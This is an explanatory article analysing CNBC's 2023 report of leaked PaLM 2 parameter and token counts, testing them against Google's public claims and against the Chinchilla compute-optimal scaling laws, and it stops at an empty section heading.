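# CNBC's 2023 report on the size and training data of Google's PaLM 2

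## What Google announced and what it left out

On 16 May 2023, the business news channel CNBC reported in *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* that Google's language model PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and that Google had trained it on 3.6 trillion tokens. CNBC had seen the figures in internal Google documents. A Google spokesperson declined to comment.

PaLM 2 is a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can answer questions, translate, and write prose and computer code. Google launched it on 10 May 2023, six days before CNBC's article, as the successor to PaLM (Pathways Language Model) of April 2022. It powered Bard, Google's rival to OpenAI's ChatGPT chatbot, and about two dozen other Google products and features. Google had published the first PaLM's size and the amount of text used to train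 it, but did not publish either figure for PaLM 2.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training corpus is the text that a developer collects for training. Training may use part of the corpus, all of it once, or all of it several times, so the number of tokens a model processes can differ from the size of the corpus.

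Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations spent on training, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A simple rule gives a good estimate of it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed. The factor of 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The rule applies to "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those N has to be the number in use.

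For the first PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, the sum is:

6 × (540 × 10⁹) × (780 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists the same figure for PaLM, about eight times the compute of OpenAI's GPT-3. According to *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (2023), PaLM's corpus contained filtered web pages, books, Wikipedia and news articles, source code from GitHub, and social media conversations. The model made exactly one pass over this corpus during training, according to the blog summary *PaLM* (2023), so the number of tokens it processed equals the size of the corpus.

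### The Chinchilla study

A developer with a given number of chips for a given number of weeks effectively has a fixed C. Because C is roughly 6ND, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that most of any extra compute should go into making the model larger. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model about five times as large and only about twice as much data. The large models of the next two years followed that pattern, growing to hundreds of billions of parameters while the training data mostly stayed near 300 billion tokens.

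Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reopened the question at DeepMind, then a separate AI laboratory under Google's parent company. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division in three ways. In the first they followed models of various sizes through training and picked out, for each amount of compute, the one with the lowest loss (the model's error in predicting text). In the second they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes on each. The losses at each budget traced a valley, and the bottom of the valley marked the best size. The third was to fit a formula to all the results:

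L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that even an ideal model would have, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the error added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the error added by training on a limited number of tokens. Minimising L while holding 6ND constant gives the best N and D for each amount of compute.

The three methods agreed closely. The optimal model size grew as compute to the power of 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, whereas the earlier work had implied 0.73. An exponent of 0.5 for size leaves 0.5 for data, so with four times the compute, a model should be twice as large and train on twice as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which makes adjustments to the model smaller as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models. A model measured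 halfway through a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so short training runs looked less effective than they were. Many of the earlier models were also small, with under 100 million parameters.

DeepMind then tested the prediction at full scale by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher, its existing 280-billion-parameter model. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on nearly every task. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla had 20 training tokens per parameter, and a ratio of about 20 to 1 became the field's rule of thumb for a compute-optimal model, one whose size and token count give the lowest prediction error for a fixed amount of training compute.

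The models of the period were far from it. The sizes and token counts below come from Hoffmann and colleagues, except for PaLM's, which come from Wei and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
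| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last column is approximate. Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher's training compute at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, and the simple rule gives a figure one-eighth lower.

PaLM appeared within weeks of the Chinchilla results, so its design could not draw on them. In an April 2022 blog post, *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that PaLM's compute could instead have trained a model of 140 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives a similar result. With D = 20N, compute is 120N², so PaLM's 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP corresponds to about 145 billion parameters and 2.9 trillion tokens. PaLM still beat Chinchilla on a range of tasks, with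 roughly five times the compute. But a successor that followed the Chinchilla results would have far fewer parameters and be trained on several times as many tokens, even if Google used no more compute.

Later studies only partly support the figure of 20 tokens per parameter. The replication attempt *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) estimates 25.6 when it includes five outlying runs, with a range that includes 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) refits the model with three ways of counting parameters and gets a ratio of around 20 each time. The optimum differs for other training data. It was only 10 to 12 on the two newer datasets in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), and in *Skaling* (2026) it falls as compute grows. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the compute of the largest runs in that analysis, *Skaling* estimates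 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, whereas the Chinchilla formula gives about 380. The ratio of 20 is therefore a fair guide to what researchers meant by "compute-optimal" in 2023, but a poor test of whether a particular model with 10 or 25 tokens per parameter is compute-optimal.

The term also covers only the compute used in training. A company that expects to run a model many millions of times may prefer a smaller one, trained on far more data than the optimum. Meta's Llama 3 8B was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

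### The launch at Google I/O

Google presented PaLM 2 on 10 May 2023 at I/O, its developer conference in Mountain View, California. In a blog post, *Introducing PaLM 2* (2023), it announced four sizes, named Gecko, Otter, Bison and Unicorn from smallest to largest. Gecko was light enough to run offline on a phone. The post described the kinds of training data: text in more than 100 languages, scientific papers, web pages with mathematical expressions, and public source code. It gave no parameter count for any size and no token count for the data.

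Google wrote in the post that a decade of scaling up neural networks had brought "surprising and delightful capabilities", but that it had also learned from its research that "it's not as simple as 'bigger is better'". At a press briefing before the event, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president at DeepMind, called parameter count "not really a useful way of thinking" about what a model can do and said people should judge a model by using it, according to TechCrunch. The only technical details TechCrunch found in the announcement were that Google had built PaLM 2 with its JAX software and its TPU v4 chips.

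Ghahramani had a point, because after Chinchilla nobody could rank two models by size alone when the smaller one might have been trained on far more text. But that is a reason to publish the token count alongside the parameter count, and Google withheld both. CNBC instead attributed the secrecy at both Google and OpenAI to competition in the business. OpenAI had withheld the details of GPT-4 when it released that model two months earlier.

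Google was explicit about the omission in one place, the model card in its *PaLM 2 Technical Report*, which came out with the launch. The card, a standard fact sheet on a model's design and uses, mentions small, medium and large variants and continues: "Further details of model size and architecture are withheld from external publication." The entry for compute requirements is "Not reported". The report calls the largest variant PaLM 2-L. The launch post gives four animal names but does not match them to the three variants on the card.

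### What Google did claim

According to CNBC, Google said in a blog post that PaLM 2 uses a "new technique" called "compute-optimal scaling", which brings faster responses, "fewer parameters to serve, and a lower serving cost". CNBC quoted Google accurately, but the words are not in the launch post as Google updated it on 12 September 2023. They appear on Google's *PaLM 2* product page, in a list of three advances over the first PaLM, and, with a Chinese translation, on Google's site for developers in China. Either CNBC described the product page as a blog post, or an earlier version of the launch post included the passage.

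Google called compute-optimal scaling new. It was new to the PaLM line, but DeepMind had recommended it a year earlier. On the product page, Google describes the technique as increasing the size of the model and the training dataset in proportion to each other. Google also says there that the technique makes PaLM 2 smaller than PaLM, which means PaLM 2 has fewer than 540 billion parameters.

The technical report has more to offer. Synced's *Google's PaLM 2 Technical Report Details the New Model Family's Research Advances* (2023), a news summary published that month, repeats its central comparison: Google spent more compute on training PaLM 2-L than on the largest PaLM, although the newer model is "significantly smaller". The report also describes the training corpus as "significantly larger than the corpus used to train PaLM". Because the first PaLM's figures are public, each comparison becomes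 a bound on an unpublished number:

- PaLM 2-L has fewer than 540 billion parameters.
- Its training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Its training corpus holds more than 780 billion tokens.

Training compute scales with the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed, so if PaLM 2-L was smaller than PaLM but used more compute, the token count must have risen by a larger factor than the size fell. At half PaLM's size, PaLM 2-L would have needed more than 1.56 trillion tokens, twice PaLM's count, to use more compute. The word "significantly" doesn't specify how much smaller the model was, so 450 billion parameters might fit the claim as well as 150 billion. Google's statement about the corpus describes the text it collected, and calculating the tokens processed from that would also require knowing how much of the text the model saw, and how many times.

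Synced also reports Google's conclusion that data and model size should grow "roughly 1:1", meaning that when the model doubles in size, the data should double too. This doesn't mean one token per parameter, which would be a worse ratio than PaLM's. A developer could follow the advice at 10 tokens per parameter or at 25, so it does little to establish the numbers Google left out.

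## What CNBC reported and how far its documents can be trusted

The CNBC reporter Jennifer Elias attributed both figures to internal Google documents "viewed by CNBC" and compared them with numbers already public. By those figures, PaLM 2 had 37% fewer parameters than the first PaLM and was trained on about 4.6 times as much text, which the headline gave as "nearly five times". Elias also compared it with Meta's LLaMA, which was announced in February 2023 and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For OpenAI, she used GPT-3's 300 billion tokens because the company had published no figure for GPT-4.

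Elias gave competition as the reason for Google's secrecy, and Computing's *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors* repeated that explanation when it covered her story. Competition also makes Google's refusal to comment hard to interpret. A company that hides a number from its competitors has the same reason not to correct a wrong one, since even a denial would tell them something, so Google would probably have declined to comment whether the figures were right or wrong.

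### What the article leaves out

CNBC did not publish the documents, and Elias did not give their date or explain why Google had written them. Without the date, readers cannot tell whether the figures describe the finished model or an earlier plan that Google may have changed. The purpose matters too, because an engineer's log is better evidence than a slide of figures copied from elsewhere.

Elias also did not specify which of the four sizes had 340 billion parameters. It was most likely the largest, Unicorn. If a smaller model had 340 billion, Unicorn would have between 340 billion and PaLM's 540 billion. This is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with the phrase "significantly smaller", which Synced repeated from the technical report.

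The two figures might not belong to the same model. Google trained all three sizes of the first PaLM on 780 billion tokens, but it had varied the amount for LaMDA, an earlier model built for conversation. Wei and colleagues list twelve or more sizes of LaMDA, and the larger ones processed between 132 billion and 674 billion tokens. If Google also varied the amount of text for PaLM 2, a token count for one size can't be paired with a parameter count for another.

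The figure of 3.6 trillion tokens could be the size of the training corpus or the number of tokens the model processed during training. The two were equal for the first PaLM but may differ for PaLM 2.

### Two slips in the wording

Elias wrote that PaLM 2 was "trained on" 340 billion parameters, and Computing copied the phrase. Developers train a model on text, not on its parameters, but Elias clearly meant that the model has that many parameters.

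She also called PaLM 2 "more powerful" than any existing model, based on public disclosures, and supported this with the token counts for LLaMA and GPT-3. But a token count measures only how much text a model was trained on. Elias gave 1.5 trillion tokens for LaMDA, almost twice PaLM's 780 billion, which by her measure should make LaMDA the stronger model. Yet Wei and colleagues name 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, on which the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did clearly better than chance while the largest LaMDA and the largest GPT-3 did not. That version of PaLM had fewer parameters and used less training compute than either.

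The two slips don't cast doubt on the documents themselves, but they suggest that Elias was not very familiar with the technical terms. This matters because the story depends on copying two numbers with the right units.

### CNBC's earlier leak

CNBC probably had access to real Google documents. Just before the launch, it had published another story based on internal material, about plans for the opening presentation at I/O. According to BGR (2023), those documents showed that Google would announce PaLM 2, that the model covered more than 100 languages, and that Google had tried it on coding, mathematics and creative writing. The Decoder's *Google to unveil new language model and Bard image AI* (2023) repeated the same details, including an internal codename, "Unified Language Model".

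The launch on 10 May confirmed the main points. *Google Adds AI Inside and Out* (2023), a summary of the event, says that Google trained PaLM 2 on more than 100 languages and that the training tasks resembled those of UL2. UL2 is an earlier Google method whose name comes from a paper on "unifying language learning paradigms". The codename fits that description, although this may be a coincidence.

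So CNBC had at least one source with access to genuine material about PaLM 2, which makes an outright forgery unlikely. That access is weaker evidence for the two figures, because the earlier story concerned things that Google was about to announce and that anyone could check within days. Google never announced the parameter and token counts, and they may have come from a different kind of document.

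### The LaMDA figure

One number in the article can be checked against Google's own publications. Elias wrote, again from the documents, that Google had trained LaMDA on 1.5 trillion tokens. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe a training dataset of 2.97 billion documents and 1.12 billion dialogues, with 1.56 trillion words in all, which software split into 2.81 trillion tokens. Wei and colleagues, also mostly at Google, report that the largest version was trained on 674 billion tokens, so it did not process the whole dataset.

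| Figure for LaMDA | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the corpus | 1.56 trillion | Thoppilan and colleagues |
| Tokens in the corpus | 2.81 trillion | Thoppilan and colleagues |
| Tokens processed by the largest model | 674 billion | Wei and colleagues |
| "Tokens", from internal documents | 1.5 trillion | CNBC |

CNBC's figure matches neither token count. It is very close to the number of words.

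The hardware that Google used gives a further check. Thoppilan and colleagues trained the largest LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, on 1,024 chips for about 57.7 days. They give a speed of 123 trillion operations per second, which must be the speed of each chip. At that rate the whole run comes to:

1,024 × (123 × 10¹²) × (57.7 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP

By the rule C ≈ 6ND, dividing the training compute by 6 × 137 billion gives about 760 billion tokens, which is the upper end of the estimate. Thoppilan and colleagues also report that training used 56.5% of the chips' capacity. If 123 trillion operations per second is a chip's maximum speed, the result drops to about 430 billion. Wei and colleagues give 674 billion, which is between the two results. Both results are far below 1.5 trillion, so the CNBC figure can't be a count of the tokens processed.

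Somebody probably took LaMDA's word count and labelled it as tokens. This would be an easy mistake, because the LaMDA paper's abstract gives only the word count, 1.56 trillion, and the token count comes later, in the section on training. Whoever compared LaMDA with newer models might have taken the number from the abstract and dropped the last digit. The mistake could have happened at Google, in which case the documents were wrong, or at CNBC. Elias described tokens as "strings of words", which suggests that she might not have noticed the difference.

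The 3.6 trillion figure for PaLM 2 could also be a word count, in which case the number of tokens and the ratio of tokens to parameters would be higher. The LaMDA error makes this a real possibility, but it seems unlikely. The 780 billion that Elias gave for the first PaLM is correct as a token count, so the article does not use words throughout. Google had also published a prominent word count for LaMDA, but there was no such number for PaLM 2 that somebody could have picked up by mistake. People training a model normally keep track of tokens, because the model processes tokens.

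The error is also in the units, since about 1.5 trillion is a real Google figure for LaMDA's training data. This slightly strengthens the case that the documents contained real numbers, but weakens the case that every number was labeled correctly. It has no bearing on the figure of 340 billion parameters, which is unlikely to be a mislabeled word count.

The largest version of LaMDA processed about 24% of the tokens in its corpus during training. Mistaking the corpus size for the amount of training would therefore overestimate its training compute by a factor of about four, whereas confusing words with tokens changes the figure by a factor of less than two. For PaLM 2, the larger uncertainty is whether 3.6 trillion is the size of the corpus or the amount of training, rather than whether it counts words or tokens.

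### What Google has disclosed since

lifearchitect (2023), in *The Memo*, a newsletter about AI, lists both PaLM 2 figures as "confirmed by CNBC". But CNBC had only reported what it saw in the documents, and confirmation would have to come from Google.

Google had an obvious occasion to provide it that autumn. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten AI developers on how much they had made public about their main models, using 100 yes-or-no questions worth one point each. Google received 40 points for PaLM 2, slightly above the average of 37. It earned 6 of the 32 points for the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 15 of 33 for the model itself, and 19 of 35 for how the company distributes the model and governs its use.

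Google scored zero on all three questions that bear on CNBC's figures: model size, training data size and amount of compute. Four of the ten developers, including Meta and Cohere, received the point for data size, and only Meta and Hugging Face received the point for model size. None received the point for compute, although several had published enough for an outsider to estimate it.

Bommasani and colleagues considered public information up to 15 September 2023, four months after CNBC's article. Google received no points for the leaked information, because the index measures what developers themselves disclose. Before publishing, the researchers sent each company its scores and gave it two weeks to object. Eight of the ten companies contested some of their scores, but Google did not. A challenge could succeed only if the company cited something already public, and Google presumably had nothing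 to cite on the size of PaLM 2, so its decision not to object is no evidence for or against the figure of 340 billion parameters.

For the 2024 edition, companies filled in reports about their own models. Google's report covered Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a later flagship model, and again listed the size of the training data as not disclosed. The average score rose to 58 that year, partly because companies published new information in their reports. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average then fell to about 40, with Google down six points from the year before.

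The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers had rewritten most of the test. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and some of the others had become stricter. But part of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Training data and compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big developers want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Each edition covers only a company's current flagship, and by 2025 Google's was Gemini 2.5, so the index no longer gave Google any reason to disclose more about PaLM 2.

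Google's researchers have been more open about the small PaLM 2 models. *AudioPaLM* (2023), published a month after CNBC's article, describes a system for recognising and translating speech. They built it by adding sound to "a PaLM-2 8B checkpoint", a saved copy of a PaLM 2 model with 8 billion parameters. Eight months later, *PaLM2-VAdapter* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gave two further sizes. Its system describes images and videos, using a PaLM 2 model of about 108 million parameters to connect a vision model to a larger PaLM 2 model, which writes the text. For the larger model, the researchers used versions they call 1B and 8B.

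These labels are approximate. With the same vision model, the complete system has 2.8 billion parameters in the 1B version and 10.8 billion in the 8B version, so the two language models differ by about 8 billion parameters rather than the 7 billion the labels imply. This may be because the labels leave out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers, as Google's count of 137 billion for LaMDA does. Embedding parameters make up a much smaller share of a very large model, so leaving them out would hardly change a figure such as 340 billion.

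Neither paper matches its models to the names Gecko, Otter, Bison and Unicorn, or gives the number of tokens Google trained them on. The papers do show that "PaLM 2" covers models ranging from about a hundred million parameters to at least 8 billion, so CNBC's figure of 340 billion can't describe the whole family. Google appears never to have published a parameter count for the largest model.

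## Testing the figures by calculation

Without a count from Google for the largest PaLM 2 model, outsiders can still check whether CNBC's two numbers fit Google's public claims and whether they fit each other. The rule C ≈ 6ND turns them into an estimate of training compute:

6 × (340 × 10⁹) × (3.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The calculation assumes that the model is dense, that both figures are for the same model, and that 3.6 trillion is the number of tokens the model processed.

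### Google's three claims

The table compares CNBC's figures with three claims from Google's technical report, which the forum discussion *link PaLM 2 technical report* quotes.

| | PaLM | PaLM 2, by CNBC's figures | Difference | Google's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 540 billion | 340 billion | 37% fewer | Significantly smaller |
| Tokens | 780 billion | 3.6 trillion | 4.6 times as many | Significantly larger corpus |
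| Compute (FLOP) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 7.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 times as much | More training compute |

All three claims hold. Yet Computing reported that CNBC's story had called Google's claims into question, because Google had spoken of "using a smaller training data set". Google had not said that. Its product page called the model, not the data, "smaller than PaLM". CNBC reported the claim correctly, but under a headline about text data, and Computing apparently took "smaller" to refer to the data as well. A few paragraphs later, Computing's article correctly explains that the number of parameters shrank.

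Google's claim that PaLM 2 used more training compute than PaLM also helps test whether 3.6 trillion is the number of tokens in the corpus or the number processed in training. To use more compute than PaLM, a dense model with 340 billion parameters has to process more than 1.24 trillion tokens, about a third of 3.6 trillion. The largest LaMDA processed a smaller share of its corpus, although sources disagree on the amount: Hoffmann and colleagues give 168 billion tokens, or 6%, and Wei and colleagues give 674 billion, or 24%. For PaLM 2, processing 6% of 3.6 trillion tokens would take 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and processing 24% would take 1.8 × 10²⁴. Both are less than PaLM's compute, which would contradict Google's claim. So if that claim and the parameter count are right and the model is dense, 3.6 trillion can't overstate the number of tokens processed by as large a factor as LaMDA's corpus size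 does.

### Half the Chinchilla ratio

The two figures are less consistent with each other. Dividing 3.6 trillion tokens by 340 billion parameters gives 10.6 tokens per parameter, about half the Chinchilla ratio of 20, although Google advertised the model as compute-optimal. In the Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues projected that 3.7 trillion tokens would be optimal for a model of 175 billion parameters, about half the size CNBC reported.

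In *PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, the researcher Lukas Finnveden (2023) pointed out the mismatch on 30 May 2023, two weeks after CNBC's article. He offered three possible explanations: PaLM 2 might not be a dense model, Google might have trained it on the same text more than once, or the leak might be wrong.

If PaLM 2 is not dense and uses 180 billion of its parameters for each token, 3.6 trillion tokens would be exactly 20 per active parameter. Training would take 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still more than PaLM's compute. With the same number of tokens, Google's claim that PaLM 2 used more compute than PaLM would hold for any number of active parameters above about 117 billion.

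Repeating the training text would raise the number of tokens per parameter. If the corpus contains 3.6 trillion tokens and the model went through it about 1.9 times, it processed 6.8 trillion tokens, again 20 per parameter. But Hoffmann and colleagues derived the ratio of 20 from training runs that all used less than one full pass over their data, and a model may learn less from repeated text than from new text.

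If the leaked figures are wrong, an error in just one of them could explain why they don't match the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the reported 3.6 trillion tokens would go with 180 billion parameters, and the reported 340 billion parameters would go with 6.8 trillion tokens.

Finnveden wanted to place PaLM 2 on graphs of benchmark performance, so he needed to know how much compute an optimally divided training run would take to match it. Assuming that the leak was not too far wrong, he set bounds of 3.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each bound follows from keeping one of CNBC's numbers and choosing the other by the 20-to-1 rule:

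- 180 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens give 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- 340 billion parameters and 6.8 trillion tokens give 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A model with 340 billion parameters trained on 3.6 trillion tokens should do at least as well as a smaller model trained on the same text, and no better than a model of the same size trained on more text. The bounds are therefore fairly safe, but they are a factor of 3.6 apart.

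### What the benchmarks could not settle

Finnveden then asked whether PaLM 2's benchmark scores could narrow the range. He had been plotting scores for GPT-3 and PaLM against each model's estimated loss and fitting S-shaped curves to the points. The PaLM 2 technical report gave one-shot results, in which the model sees one worked example before each question, so he compared them with one-shot results for the two older models.

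PaLM 2 did slightly better on average than the curves predicted when placed at the lower bound, and slightly worse when placed at the upper bound. Finnveden concluded that the graph didn't really help to distinguish between the two bounds. For his later forecasts, he treated PaLM 2 as equal to a compute-optimal model with 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is both the figure 6ND gives and the geometric mean of his two bounds.

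Finnveden's method could hardly have given a more precise answer, because most of the points behind the curves came from GPT-3 models and their positions were uncertain. OpenAI had trained every size of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and Finnveden doubted that the smaller ones had made full use of that much text. He therefore estimated their loss indirectly, using the older scaling laws. This changed the equivalent compute by a factor of about four for the smallest models and 1.6 for the full-size GPT-3, compared with entering sizes and token counts directly in the Chinchilla formula. Each of the bounds for PaLM 2 is only a factor of 1.9 from the middle of the range.

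Benchmark scores also depend on more than compute. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes a passage in which Google credits PaLM 2's results to "meticulous data selection and efficient architecture/objectives". If Google was right, PaLM 2 should score higher than an older model with the same compute, so an estimate of its compute based on its scores would be too high.

### How much the ratio matters

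If training on only 10.6 tokens per parameter made the model much worse, that ratio would be strong evidence against the leak, since Google would be unlikely to waste an expensive training run. The Chinchilla loss formula estimates how much worse the model would be. For 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 247 billion parameters and 4.9 trillion tokens. CNBC's figures describe a model 37% larger, trained on 27% fewer tokens.

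Finnveden quotes the formula without the constant E, which leaves the reducible loss, the part of the error that more parameters or more text can remove:

reducible loss = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For CNBC's figures, the parameter term is 0.049 and the data term is 0.125, for a total of 0.174. For the 20-to-1 model, the terms are 0.054 and 0.115, for a total of 0.169. Having fewer parameters raises the 20-to-1 model's total a little, but the extra text lowers it by slightly more. The total for the first PaLM is 0.234. By this formula, a model with CNBC's figures would achieve about 92% of the improvement over PaLM that the 20-to-1 model would.

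These coefficients have a known fault. Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a chart, fitted the formula again and got clearly different coefficients. The difference came partly from rounding, because DeepMind's paper printed the exponent for the data term as 0.28 when the fitted value was 0.2849. The rest arose because DeepMind's researchers averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before it found the best answer.

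The fault matters here because the original coefficients favour too much text. They imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had 20, so they exaggerate the penalty for a low ratio. Even the rounding of the exponents matters more than the gap between the two models. With unrounded values, the loss for CNBC's figures falls from 0.174 to 0.159, three times as large a change as the gap itself. The refitted formula is:

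reducible loss = 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

It implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Chinchilla. With these coefficients the gap almost disappears.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss, original | Reducible loss, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 0.234 | 0.1332 |
| PaLM 2, by CNBC's figures | 340 billion | 3.6 trillion | 0.174 | 0.1003 |
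| 20-to-1 model with the same compute | 247 billion | 4.9 trillion | 0.169 | 0.0999 |

Under the refitted formula, a training run with the ideal balance of model size and data could match a model with CNBC's figures using about 2% less compute. Besiroglu and colleagues could read each loss off the chart only to within about 0.01, which is far more than the difference of 0.0004 between the two models, so the formula can't show which would be better in practice.

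Both versions of the formula also rest on models with at most about 16 billion parameters, so applying them to 340 billion is a long extrapolation. But experiments at Meta support the general result. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers trained models of many sizes at each of several compute budgets, up to 10²² FLOP, and plotted the loss against the number of training tokens. The curves became flatter around their lowest points as compute grew. The researchers concluded that small changes in the balance between model size and training text would make little difference to their largest model, and rounded its size from the predicted 402 billion parameters to 405 billion. That departure is much smaller than 37%, and the model used five times PaLM 2's estimated compute.

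The computing power needed to run the model is a better reason to find 340 billion odd. A dense model needs computing power roughly in proportion to its parameters, so a 340-billion-parameter model uses about 37% more per word than a 247-billion-parameter model of nearly the same quality. With about two dozen products to run on PaLM 2, Google had good reason to train a smaller model on more than 20 tokens per parameter. It may have chosen a larger one because it had less good text than it wanted, or because it expected to serve most users with the smaller sizes of PaLM 2. Data limits also influenced the size of Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best size for its compute was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and they chose 70 billion partly because of those limits.

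### Whether 20 was the right target for Google

The comparison so far uses 20 tokens per parameter as the optimum, but Google derived its own scaling laws from its own data and may have found a different ratio. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues found that better data lowers the optimal number of tokens per parameter. Google stressed the quality of PaLM 2's data, so a low optimum would not be surprising.

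Other developers' results differ widely. Meta's prediction for Llama 3 was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls as models grow, because the optimal size rises as compute to the power of 0.575 and the optimal number of tokens rises as compute to the power of 0.424. With those exponents, a ratio of 20 at Chinchilla's compute would drop to about 14 at 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The refits of DeepMind's data in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* show a much slower decline, of roughly one token per parameter or less for every tenfold increase in compute.

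The ratio also depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. For *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 1,000 models in which they could set the average token length. They found that the optimal amount of text per parameter stays nearly constant when measured in bytes, the units in which computers store text, but changes when measured in tokens. For English, the optimum was about 60 bytes per parameter. A widely used type of tokenizer packs 4.57 bytes of English into each token, which makes the optimum about 13 tokens per parameter. If PaLM 2's tokens averaged 5.7 bytes, the optimum by this measure would be 10.6 tokens per parameter.

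PaLM 2 plausibly used long tokens. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary can store more whole words and long pieces of words, so it needs fewer tokens for the same text. Chinchilla's vocabulary had 32,000 entries and the first PaLM's had 256,000, according to *Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* (2023). If Google kept 256,000 entries, 3.6 trillion PaLM 2 tokens would contain more English text than 3.6 trillion Chinchilla tokens. Meta fit about 24% more English characters into each token with Llama 3's new 128,000-entry tokenizer. A gain of that size would raise PaLM 2's 10.6 tokens per parameter to the equivalent of about 13, still short of 20. Limisiewicz and colleagues also ran their experiments with far less compute than Google used.

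### If 3.6 trillion were words

CNBC probably reported LaMDA's word count as a token count. If it made the same mistake with PaLM 2, correcting it would close the gap in the ratio. No document supports this conjecture, and neither CNBC nor Finnveden raised it.

Thoppilan and colleagues published word and token counts for LaMDA's corpus that give a ratio of 1.8 tokens per word. At that ratio, 3.6 trillion words would be about 6.5 trillion tokens. PaLM 2 would then have 19 tokens per parameter, close to the Chinchilla ratio, and its training compute would be 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about five times PaLM's. These results are consistent with all of Google's claims.

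Any correction by a factor of about two gives a ratio near 20. Two passes over the text would have that effect, as would a model that used half its parameters for each token. The match is therefore no reason to prefer the word-count theory to Finnveden's explanations.

The rate of 1.8 may also be wrong for PaLM 2. LaMDA's tokenizer had a vocabulary of 32,000, and a larger one would split fewer words. At 1.3 tokens per word, the ratio would be only 14. The rate could also be higher than LaMDA's, because tokenizers often cut words from less common languages into more pieces. More than 90% of LaMDA's training data was English, whereas Google trained PaLM 2 on many more languages and on source code. At 2.5 tokens per word, the ratio would be 26. It's also unclear what would count as a word in such a corpus, since Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words and program code is full of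 symbols. The low ratio reduces predicted performance so little that a mislabelled unit isn't needed to explain it.

### Other figures that would pass

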